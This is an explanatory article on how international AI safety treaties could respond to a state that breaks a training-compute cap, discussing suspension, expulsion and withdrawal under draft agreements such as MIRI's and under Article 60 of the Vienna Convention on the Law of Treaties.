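# Suspension and expulsion of members in international AI safety agreements

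## What an AI agreement could do to a member that breaks it

An international AI safety agreement would be a treaty in which states accept limits on the AI systems they build, or let their companies build, in return for the same restraint from others. Some proposals add a shared benefit, such as access to AI chips. As of December 5, 2026, no binding agreement limits frontier AI, although several groups have published drafts. Negotiators will have to decide what happens to a member that breaks the agreement, and in particular whether the others may suspend or expel it. Most of the evidence on this comes from treaties on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons, trade and the ozone layer.

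Suppose twelve states have agreed not to train any AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing power. They have set up a corps of inspectors, a council in which each state has one vote, and a shared programme that supplies members with chips for permitted uses. In the third year, the inspectors notice that a data centre in one of the twelve states draws far more electricity than its declared work needs. The government says the site does weather forecasting. Two months later, an engineer hands over logs of a training run that is well above the cap and still under way.

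A state that has accepted a treaty is a *party* to it, and a state that belongs to an organization is a *member*. The twelve states are both parties and members, as states are under many real agreements. A party that breaks an agreement's central obligations, openly or in secret, is a *defector*.

### The range of responses

The mildest thing the other eleven can do is consult, which means asking the government to explain itself. The meter readings could be wrong, a company could have passed the cap without its government's knowledge, or the parties could disagree in good faith about how to count, such as whether later fine-tuning of a finished model adds to the total. In all of these cases the sensible outcome is a correction and no penalty. But consultation takes time, and a government that means to finish a large training run, which takes weeks or months, can prolong the talks until it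 is done.

The council can next ask for closer inspection, including more visits, monitoring equipment on the chips, and a halt to the training run while inspectors work. An innocent state loses little by agreeing. But inspectors need the government's permission to enter a site, and a refusal is suspicious without being proof of a violation.

The council can then take away the defector's vote. A powerful state loses mostly prestige from this, unless the organization works by a *consensus rule*, under which any one member's objection blocks a decision. Under that rule, a defector that keeps its vote can block every further measure against itself, so the other members may have to remove its vote before they can do anything else.

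Loss of shared benefits is the first step that does material harm to the defector. The common programme stops shipping it chips, and the other members may also cut off technical help or joint research. The harm depends on how badly the defector needs what it has lost and whether it can get it elsewhere.

Expulsion removes every right of membership at once. Collective sanctions go beyond membership rights. The other eleven members jointly restrict the defector's trade or finance, or stop their companies from selling it chips on the open market. States can sanction both members and outsiders, so sanctions can follow an expulsion or replace it. Sanctions also harm the states that impose them, so each of the eleven has some reason to hope that the other ten will impose them instead.

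Finally, the other parties can abandon the treaty and resume their own training. This is the most severe response, and it affects everyone, including the states that complied. If the parties agreed to the cap because they thought unrestrained training endangered them all, punishing the defector this way would bring back that danger. The threat may still deter a state that expects to lose an open race. Parties may also withdraw more out of fear than to punish, since a government that believes a rival is weeks from finishing a dangerous system may not want to stay bound by the treaty.

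The eleven do not have to take these steps in order. If a training run were under way, they would have good reason to skip some, because a finished model is a file that people can copy and hide, and inspectors could hardly confirm that every copy had been deleted.

### Suspension, expulsion and withdrawal

"Suspension" has two meanings in this field, with nearly opposite effects. *Suspension of a member* temporarily removes some or all of a state's rights under an agreement while it remains a member. The defector in the example would lose its vote and its chip deliveries but would still have to respect the cap and admit inspectors. *Suspension of a treaty* temporarily halts the obligations themselves between some or all of the parties. The eleven would stop observing the cap until the defector complied again. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules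 for treaties, covers halting or ending obligations, not membership.

A halt of this kind works better for obligations that a state can suspend toward one other state alone. If one state raises its tariffs in breach of a trade agreement, the injured state can raise tariffs against that state alone. But a state that exceeds a training cap in response to a breach can't limit the effect to the defector, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous to the other ten states.

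*Expulsion* ends a state's membership against its will, whereas *withdrawal* is the state's own decision to end its membership or its treaty obligations. Many treaties contain an *exit clause*, which sets out whether a party may withdraw, on what grounds and with how much warning. The *notice period* is the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and its departure. Whether expelled or withdrawing, a state normally ends up in the same legal position, outside the agreement.

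The central difficulty with expelling a member from an AI agreement is that expulsion normally ends a state's duties along with its rights. This matters little to many organizations, such as a tennis club, which loses only a subscription. But states join a training cap mainly to secure one another's restraint, so expelling a defector releases it from the promise the others wanted. The expelled state can then continue its training run without breaching the agreement, and inspectors lose their right to enter the data centre.

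Expulsion does not cause the original breach, but it may release the defector from obligations it still keeps, since breach is seldom total. A state may exceed the cap at one site and comply at five others, or admit inspectors to most of its data centres but not to one. While it remains a party, the others can demand access to every site, and they can call the training run unlawful when they ask outside states to join in sanctions. A later government can also return to compliance without reapplying. Expulsion puts all of this at risk. It could even reward the defector. If members must give a year's notice to withdraw but expulsion takes effect at once, a state could leave sooner by breaking the rules and getting caught.

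Keeping a member that has been proven to cheat also does harm, because it can still vote, learn how the inspectors plan their work and draw on the chip programme, and the other members see that cheating goes unpunished. Suspension is the obvious compromise, because it removes the member's rights but keeps its duties in force. Drafters could also try to write duties that continue after membership ends, though a state that ignored the cap as a member may well ignore it afterwards.

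Whichever form the penalty takes, there has to be something to withhold. An *excludable benefit* is one that suppliers can deny to one state while others keep it. Chip deliveries are excludable because the programme can ship to eleven members and skip the twelfth. The safety that comes from other states' restraint is not excludable. If eleven states refrain from building a system that might escape human control, their restraint protects the defector as much as anyone else, whether it is a member, a suspended member or an outsider. The defector can also benefit from its own training run. The eleven can take that safety away only by giving up their restraint, and then they lose it too. An agreement that offered its members nothing except mutual restraint would therefore leave the council with very little to withhold.

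### Why proposed limits usually fall on compute

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and specialized chips supply most of it. Negotiators would presumably prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Algorithms and data are hard to police because people can easily copy them. Chips are easier to police because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large cluster needs a lot of electricity and cooling.

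A limit on AI training would usually cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. The leading AI chips of 2023 perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If such chips do useful work 40% of the time, a developer would need about 32,000 of them to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That many chips need a large industrial site, which is hard to hide. Reaching a cap a hundred times lower would take only about 320 chips, which fit in an ordinary building, so a stricter cap is harder to verify. Faster chips reduce the number needed in both cases. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap becomes less effective over time.

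### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement in force resembles that of the twelve states. The closest is an arrangement between the United States and China, which have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. Officials had already held a first round that month as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments published slightly different texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with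 the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version announces an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas the draft agreements use *superintelligence* only for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The incident channel has few public rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November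 will discuss"), argued that the channel could not rest on verbal promises, and that the two sides should settle which events each must report, how fast, and what happens if one fails to report. A rule on failure to report would be a first, small example of the problem the twelve states face.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed shared testing methods and the alert channel among the dialogue's subjects. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. The leaders met on November 19. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*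 (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the exchange as set for November. As of December 5, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The leaders' own conversation could perhaps count as the exchange, but it lasted about an hour and also had to cover trade and Iran.

Trump left Shenzhen speaking of an agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also spoke against strong regulation of the technology that day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

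Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A council that could suspend members would presumably count as global governance. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because the American and Chinese governments both treat AI as an area of economic and military competition.

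Chips are part of that competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance also reports, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over chips as unresolved. Washington is therefore already withholding the most obvious excludable benefit from a state that has made no promise to limit its AI. A threat to cut off chips would do little to deter Beijing from breaking an agreement unless the agreement had first given it a supply to lose.

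*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), named six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitments are by companies, and the Accord places no obligation on any state, so a company that dropped its commitments would not put the United States in breach of a treaty.

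## What the draft AI agreements say about breach and withdrawal

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, most with a commentary. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration for governments to rework, describe its numbers as guesses, and concede that the political will to sign it does not yet exist. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition, open to other states, that halts progress toward superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, also a non-profit, instead proposed a fixed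 delay until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### The limits and who enforces them

Article IV of the MIRI draft bars parties from carrying out or permitting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The 10^24 cap is low enough to prohibit a run the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set this cap below the level at which they expect danger, partly to allow for better algorithms.

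Inspectors can check such limits only if they know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Each party would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A party could therefore break the agreement in many small ways that have little to do with superintelligence, such as updating its register late or moving chips without notice.

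Training beyond the limits is more serious. Under Article II, the coalition must assume that any unauthorized development above them aims at superintelligence. Accusers therefore would not have to prove intent, which they could hardly do anyway. But a company that exceeded the limits through a counting error would fall into the agreement's most serious category, along with a secret military project.

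The coalition would have two organs, an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. The technical body, under a Director-General, would track chips, coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. Either Council member could veto its decisions. The other parties would have no vote, but they could complain about one another, request inspections, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

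### Following an accusation through Article XI

Suppose the country with the suspicious weather centre has joined this coalition and has no seat on the Council. Another party notifies it of the concern and informs the Council and the Director-General. The government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Article XI draws. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can go to the Council, which may ask for a technical report or approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. The host and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, and the Council can send no more than 20 such inspections to one country in a year.

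On the assumptions used earlier (10^15 operations a second per chip, 40% of them useful), 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, before the clarification was due. A run that has only just crossed that line will probably not produce a model stronger than those already in circulation, at least with the algorithms of 2025. The same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a week of questions would be a minor delay in dealing with a run of that size. The next stage is weaker, because Article XI sets no deadline for the Council to reach a decision.

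If the Council finds a violation, Article XI says it may require additional monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take Protective Actions. Protective Actions are direct measures to stop a dangerous project, including military force in the extreme case.

These provisions depend on evidence of a violation, and even a procedure that runs on a timetable of days does little if nobody has noticed one. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) admitted that small data centres would be hard to find and called verifying a research ban one of the plan's "big question marks". Scher also worried that the United States and China might each divert some chips and scientists to a secret project before monitoring began.

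### No power to suspend or expel

None of the four measures suspends or expels a member. Article II defines twenty terms, and none concerns the loss of membership. Article III makes every party a member of the coalition and provides no way to remove one. The only person the Council can dismiss is the Director-General. The articles on disputes, amendment and withdrawal do not provide for suspension or expulsion either.

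The omission matters less for an ordinary party, which has no vote to lose. The main benefit of its membership is the lawful use of AI chips. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI also suggested rewarding members with access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members with technical help. A party ordered to give up hardware loses much of this but remains bound by the training limits and open to inspection. Such an order is very close to suspension, though the draft never uses that word.

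The Council might even be able to take actions beyond the four in Article XI without changing the text. Its actions "may include" those four, so a united Council could probably also stop chip deliveries to a defector or exclude it from debates.

Expulsion would be much harder to justify under this draft. Article I would deny the expelled state its chips, but they would remain in its data centres, out of the inspectors' reach. A state that withdraws must first hand over or disable its hardware, but a state that the Council expelled would have no such duty, because Article XV covers only withdrawal. Drafters who wanted an expulsion clause would have to extend the duty to expelled states and find a way to make them comply.

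The United States and China could add such a clause later without the other parties' agreement, because amendments take effect once the Council reaches consensus. But neither country could impose the clause on the other, and they are the two countries most able to build what the agreement forbids.

### When the accused sits on the Council

Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and Article X repeats the requirement for challenge inspections. No rule makes an accused member stand aside. If the weather centre were in the United States or China, that country could block the inspection, then block the finding of violation and every measure that depends on it. A lawyer might argue that a finding of violation is not a "proactive" decision, but the draft does not define the word, and a government facing sanctions would read it in its own favour.

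The other member could still respond. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both, so a Council veto could not hide what the inspectors already had. Each country's inspectors must also approve in writing any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either side may refuse. The technical body must approve every transfer of chips, and either Council member can veto its decisions. One superpower could use these powers to hold up much of the other's permitted training and its chip imports without proving a violation. Scher and colleagues do not present the vetoes as penalties, but the vetoes would work as an informal suspension. The accused could do the same in return, and a dispute over one data centre might stall lawful AI work in both countries.

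Article XII goes further and requires no vote. Any party with "credible evidence" that a state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits may take Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate. Because the coalition must presume that unauthorized training above the cap aims at superintelligence, evidence of such training would largely meet this test. Except in emergencies, milder steps come first, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The parties promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the conditions. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a ruling against its own action.

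An accusation between the two leading members could therefore go from an unanswered complaint to unilateral action without any collective judgment. Scher and colleagues accept this. They regard the threat of Protective Actions as the core of the deterrent, and they point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They also cite the Cold War precedents of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties, under which each side judged the other's compliance for itself, with no third party to rule on it. Such a dispute can end in withdrawal, as it did when the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

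The consensus rule has a political purpose, since the United States or China would be very unlikely to join a body that could find it in breach over its own objection. But the rule also means that the agreement's most orderly procedure is for the states that matter least to its success.

### Leaving under Article XV

Under Article XV, any party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often use this formula. The party does not have to name the events, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

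During those 12 months, the departing state must cooperate until the coalition can certify that the state will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. In particular, it must move all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of the country, into Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues write that these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. To leave, a country with a large AI industry would have to give up the machines that run its existing AI services as well as those that could train a new model.

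A government that wants to leave in order to train a forbidden model will not first destroy the hardware it needs. One that is tired of the cost or of the inspectors might comply with the clause, especially if it has few chips. The clause could therefore help the remaining parties judge why a state is leaving. Refusing to hand over hardware while still a party would itself be a breach, which would warn the others and give them a clear legal complaint.

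How much warning a withdrawal gives depends on when the state starts removing its chips. It must remove them during the 12 months after it gives notice, but no article sets a date by which it must start. A country that kept 100,000 chips training from the day it gave notice would pass 10^27 FLOP within the year, a thousand times the cap. Inspectors at the site would presumably see this. If the country were the United States or China, however, it would still hold its Council seat, so it could block any collective response and vote on where its own chips should go. The draft also has no rule for what happens to a two-member Council after one member leaves.

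Under Article XV, a former party remains subject to Protective Actions, including the use of force, if credible evidence shows that it is working toward superintelligence. This means a defector could not escape the threat of force by leaving, and it makes expulsion less useful to the coalition, which can already act against members and outsiders on the same grounds. But the promise not to retaliate binds only parties, so a state that had left could treat any attack on its data centres as an ordinary act of aggression and respond accordingly.

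Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may achieve little. They want barriers to withdrawal because one country leaving to race to superintelligence could lead others to follow, but they call creating such barriers challenging in practice. Their example is North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The draft omits stronger measures they mention, such as hardware locks that would let other parties disable a withdrawing country's chips, in favour of what they call "minimal deterrence methods".

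A state that leaves is also more dangerous than one that never joined. The coalition would contain most of the world's AI hardware, so MIRI describes a withdrawing state as an "outsized risk". According to the same post, if one state began racing to develop AI, other countries that had their own chips and doubted they could stop it might also drop the agreement and start training.

Readers of the report raised similar worries online. One called the withdrawal terms undercooked and asked what superpower would give an institution power it could never take back. This reader noted that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of atomic weapons after the Second World War, and wanted sanctions spelled out in more detail. A member of the drafting team replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the specific terms. They put more weight on incentives,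 arguing that if leaders feared superintelligence enough to sign, a state outside the agreement would get no chips or would risk having its AI projects disrupted, so leaving would look unattractive whatever Article XV contained.

That reply is reasonable, but it depends on the leaders who signed, or successors who share their fear, staying in power. An exit clause has to work after an election or a coup has brought in someone who thinks the danger was exaggerated. Another commenter, who had taken part in war games in which this kind of regime often broke down, strongly favoured making it harder to leave.

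### A Council that votes, and lighter treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier design by the same circle of researchers, treats an accused Council member quite differently. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same training limits as the later draft and nearly the same articles on disputes, Protective Actions and withdrawal, and it also lacks any clause on suspending or expelling a member. But its Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected to two-year terms, and it decides most matters by majority.

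Under that rule, an accused superpower could not block a decision against it with its own vote alone. With all 15 members present, it would need seven others to oppose or abstain with it. It could more easily block the decision by denying the Council its quorum of two thirds, or ten members, which would only require the accused and five other members to stay away. An elected member that cheated might also lose its seat at the next election, while the five permanent members would keep theirs whatever they did.

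The treaty draft also presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties and denial for sales to outsiders. It makes no such presumption for chipmaking machines, even between parties. The agency that runs the treaty must first weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty. A state that looked ready to leave could lose access to the most valuable equipment before it had broken any rule, and without a vote on its membership.

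The later version drops the central agency and leaves most of the verification to the United States and China, whose intelligence services already do such work. The two countries might conceivably accept this design, but it lacks the earlier version's procedure for finding a party in breach, which was the only one that could have been used against either of them. This loss is real but easy to overrate, because a majority of the Council could declare a superpower in breach but could not make it stop. Adding an expulsion clause to the earlier design would also be hard, since a single party could defeat an amendment.

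Lighter proposals leave even more to the parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, were convinced that the risk was acceptable. If an institute was not convinced, the parties would have to ensure that development paused. The recommended provisions contain no penalty for a state that refuses to make its own company pause, and no terms for suspension or exit. States "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, which may be enough when a company defies its government but leaves nobody to enforce the pause when the government also wants the model.

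States have adopted one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which was the first of its kind according to Scholefield and colleagues. It does not cap training, so its members have not had to decide how to respond to a state that trains a forbidden model.

The same review describes a plan that comes closer to suspension than any of these texts. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify whether states enforce common AI standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Presumably the organization could also withdraw the certificate of a state that stopped enforcing the standards, and the other members would then have to restrict their AI trade with that state until it met the standards again. Members would not have to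 negotiate new sanctions each time, and any member that did not restrict its trade would risk losing its own certificate.

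## Breach under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties

The draft AI agreements contain no rule for suspending or expelling a member, so the general law of treaties would apply to a breach. Much of that law is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and supplies default rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. Article 60 covers breach. Other articles provide grounds for leaving or ending a treaty that do not require a breach, such as withdrawal (Articles 54 and 56) and a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62).

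The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. China and Russia are parties, though both refused to accept Article 66, on settling disputes. All three must still follow *customary law*, the unwritten rules that states observe out of a sense of legal duty, which includes much of Article 60. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, wrote in its advisory opinion *Namibia (S.W. Africa)* (1971) that the Convention's rules on breach codified existing custom "in many respects".

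### When a breach is material

Article 60 applies only to a *material breach*, which can take two forms. The first is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, such as when a government announces that it is no longer bound without using the exit clause or any other legal ground. The second is a violation of any provision essential to achieving the treaty's purpose. Secret training above an agreed cap would almost certainly qualify.

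The second form depends on how important the provision is, and the text does not specify how large the violation must be. According to the commentary in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that prepared the Convention, preferred "material" to "fundamental" because a state may have joined a treaty relying on its supporting provisions. Inspection is the obvious example of such a provision, so a government that locked inspectors out of a data centre could be in material breach of an AI agreement even if nobody had trained a model there.

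It is less clear how minor a violation can be and still count as a material breach. A register of chip clusters is useless if nobody updates it, so an eager accuser might call even a late update a material breach. The International Law Commission agreed unanimously that only serious breaches should count, but its definition leaves room for argument. Its members saw the difficulty early. In the *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963), Herbert Briggs, the American member, complained that almost any breach would fit one of the formulas then under discussion, and Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq pointed out that a rule might matter greatly to one party and much less to another. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid most of this dispute by listing the violations they regard as material.

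The Commission also worried about pretexts, and its commentary observes that many governments that denounced a treaty over a breach had wanted to leave for other reasons. Under Article 60, therefore, even a serious breach never ends a treaty by itself. It only gives the other parties a ground they may "invoke" for ending or suspending it, and the accused state may dispute both the facts and their importance.

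### Two parties, then five

If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. This rule would apply to an agreement between the United States and China alone. The injured state could, for example, suspend a cap on training but keep the inspections, whereas a state that uses an exit clause must normally leave the whole treaty. The injured state would not have to consider third parties, because no other state would have relied on the agreement.

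The law on breach is harder to apply when a treaty has more parties. Suppose that five states, A to E, have agreed to a cap of 10^24 FLOP and have written no clause on breach. E secretly trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips about 29 days on the assumptions used earlier. An engineer leaks the logs, and nobody seriously doubts them.

If A, B, C and D all agree, they may suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and E or among all five. E has no vote. This is the closest that the default law comes to expulsion, since the four can end their treaty relations with E and keep the cap among themselves. They can also suspend only part of the treaty with E, for example by cutting off its technical help and its share of a common chip supply while leaving the cap and the inspections in force. That would amount to suspending a member without releasing it from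 its duties, which is presumably what most drafters would want.

But all four have to agree. If D is E's ally, or sells E its electricity equipment, or has a secret project of its own, D can refuse, and then A, B and C cannot use this rule. D does not have to give a reason. In a treaty with 150 parties, any one of 149 governments could do the same. Article 58 allows some parties to suspend a treaty among themselves, but only if this does not affect the other parties' rights and is compatible with the treaty's purpose. A, B and C could hardly use it to suspend a training cap, because D joined so that they would limit their training.

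A party "specially affected" by the breach may act alone to suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state, but may not terminate it. The International Law Commission thought that suspension would normally protect such a party adequately, and that it would be unfair to let a defaulting state enforce a treaty against a state it had wronged.

It is hard to say whom a secret training run specially affects. If the danger is that the model escapes human control, it affects every party in much the same way. A might have a better claim if E had used chips that A supplied for hospitals, or had started from a model stolen from one of A's companies. Even then, A could suspend only the obligations it owes to E separately, such as delivering chips or sharing research. It could not exceed the cap toward E alone, so this rule is useful only if the drafters have given the parties separate obligations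 to one another.

### The rule for disarmament treaties

A third rule allows any innocent party to suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", in its relations with all other parties, without their consent. It applies if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party with respect to further performance.

The International Law Commission added this rule because governments had raised the problem of disarmament treaties, in which one party's breach tends to undermine the arrangement for all. A state whose neighbour has started building forbidden missiles could wait for unanimous action, but that might never come. It could suspend its obligations toward the neighbour alone, but if it then built missiles, it would also break its promise to states that had done nothing wrong. If it didn't build them, it might have no protection against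 the neighbour's weapons. The Commission concluded that the law had to let such a state suspend its obligations toward all parties.

A training cap resembles a disarmament treaty in this respect, so A would have a good argument that E's run entitled A to stop observing the cap. E might answer that its model used only about three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and had not changed any party's position. That answer has some merit as policy, but the Convention's wording counts against it, because the test concerns the character of the treaty rather than how dangerous a particular breach turned out to be.

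Suppose A suspends and trains its own model with 10^25 FLOP. This is lawful, so the others have no complaint against it under the treaty. B had trusted A and feared only E, but it now sees two states training above the cap, and E's original breach gives B the same right to suspend. If B does so, C and D will find it hard to hold back.

Suspension also releases both sides from their obligations. Under the International Law Commission's (1966) draft rule on consequences, parties between which a treaty is suspended need not perform it toward each other. Once A has suspended the treaty toward everyone, E owes A no restraint either. If all four suspend, E owes no one restraint. It would still be responsible for the run it had already carried out, but it could lawfully start the next one.

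The default law therefore makes it easier to dissolve the treaty than to isolate the state that broke it. All four innocent parties must agree to remove E, so D alone can prevent it, but a single party can start the treaty's collapse and no other party can veto that.

The Commission had reason to draft the rule this way. A rule that kept A disarmed while E armed would have been worse for A, and few governments would join a treaty on those terms. The threat of a general collapse may also deter E, if E would do badly in an open race. A could also suspend the treaty only in part, for instance by withholding data about its own clusters while keeping to the cap.

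The Commission's draft also requires states to refrain, while a treaty is suspended, from acts that would tend to make it impossible to resume. The final text of the Convention is stricter, replacing "render impossible" with "obstruct". This could matter a good deal for an AI agreement, because a state cannot prove that it has deleted a model in the way it can dismantle a missile in front of inspectors when a treaty resumes. B could argue that A may stop reporting and stop admitting inspectors during the suspension but may not train a model that would make the old cap pointless. It is unclear how much training this duty would forbid, since a ban on all training would leave A with little to gain from suspending the treaty.

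### What the drafters can change

These rules are all defaults. Article 60 leaves intact "any provision in the treaty applicable in the event of a breach", so negotiators can write rules better suited to their subject. They could let three of the four innocent parties suspend E's benefits. They could also require a joint decision before anyone responds to a breach by training above the cap. If they want to remove each party's right to suspend on its own, they should do so expressly. A clause that only added a new penalty might leave the Article 60 rights in place, and A could then claim both.

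The International Air Services Transit Agreement, under which airlines may fly over other members' territory, contains a working model of such a clause. The International Court of Justice quotes it in *ICAO Council* (1972). A state that suffers "injustice or hardship" from another's action can take the matter to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The Council investigates, brings the states together for consultation and may recommend a correction. If the other state unreasonably fails to make the correction, ICAO's Assembly may, by a two-thirds vote, suspend that state's rights and privileges under the agreement until it does. According to the Court, this procedure is mainly for conduct that is lawful but harmful, so a state can have its rights suspended without having broken any rule.

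A vote of this kind prevents a single state from blocking a suspension, but in a small treaty the outcome depends on whether the accused state may vote. If all five states in the example vote, A, B and C have 60%, and D and E can together block the suspension. If E, the accused, cannot vote, A, B and C have 75% and win. The Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, bars members of the ICAO Council from voting on legal disputes to which they are parties, but the MIRI draft has no equivalent rule.

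Under Article 5, the Vienna Convention applies to a treaty that founds an international organization, but without prejudice to the organization's own rules. If an AI agency's charter said how members could take away a state's vote, the charter would govern. Members of the International Law Commission wanted to leave room for this variety. According to the Commission's record of its 1963 debate, the Soviet member, Grigory Tunkin, argued that each organization could be left to solve the difficult problems of its own charter. Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia was uneasy about letting a non-judicial organ decide whether a state had violated a treaty, since this would move the matter from law into politics.

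If the charter has no rules on suspending or expelling members, Article 60 is only a partial substitute. It sets out when states may stop performing a treaty, but it has no procedure for a council to remove one member's vote while the treaty continues for everyone. Negotiators who want a council to have that power should write it into the charter.

Article 60 also has an exception for humanitarian treaties. A party may not use a breach to suspend provisions that protect the human person, in particular bans on reprisals against the people whom such treaties protect. For example, a government cannot mistreat prisoners of war because its enemy does. The exception grew out of the Geneva Conventions and similar texts, which protect individuals in a government's power. A limit on arithmetic operations is very different from those protections, though one could argue that a treaty meant to prevent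 human extinction protects the human person more than any other. A clause forbidding AI systems to select human targets would fit the exception better.

Drafters could still borrow the idea and provide that the cap survives any party's breach, so that E's cheating would release nobody. This would prevent the collapse on paper, but it would require A to stay below the cap while E exceeded it, the situation the rule for disarmament treaties was meant to prevent. Governments might accept this for a limited time, say 60 days, while they tried to stop E by other means.

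### Notice, waiting and objection

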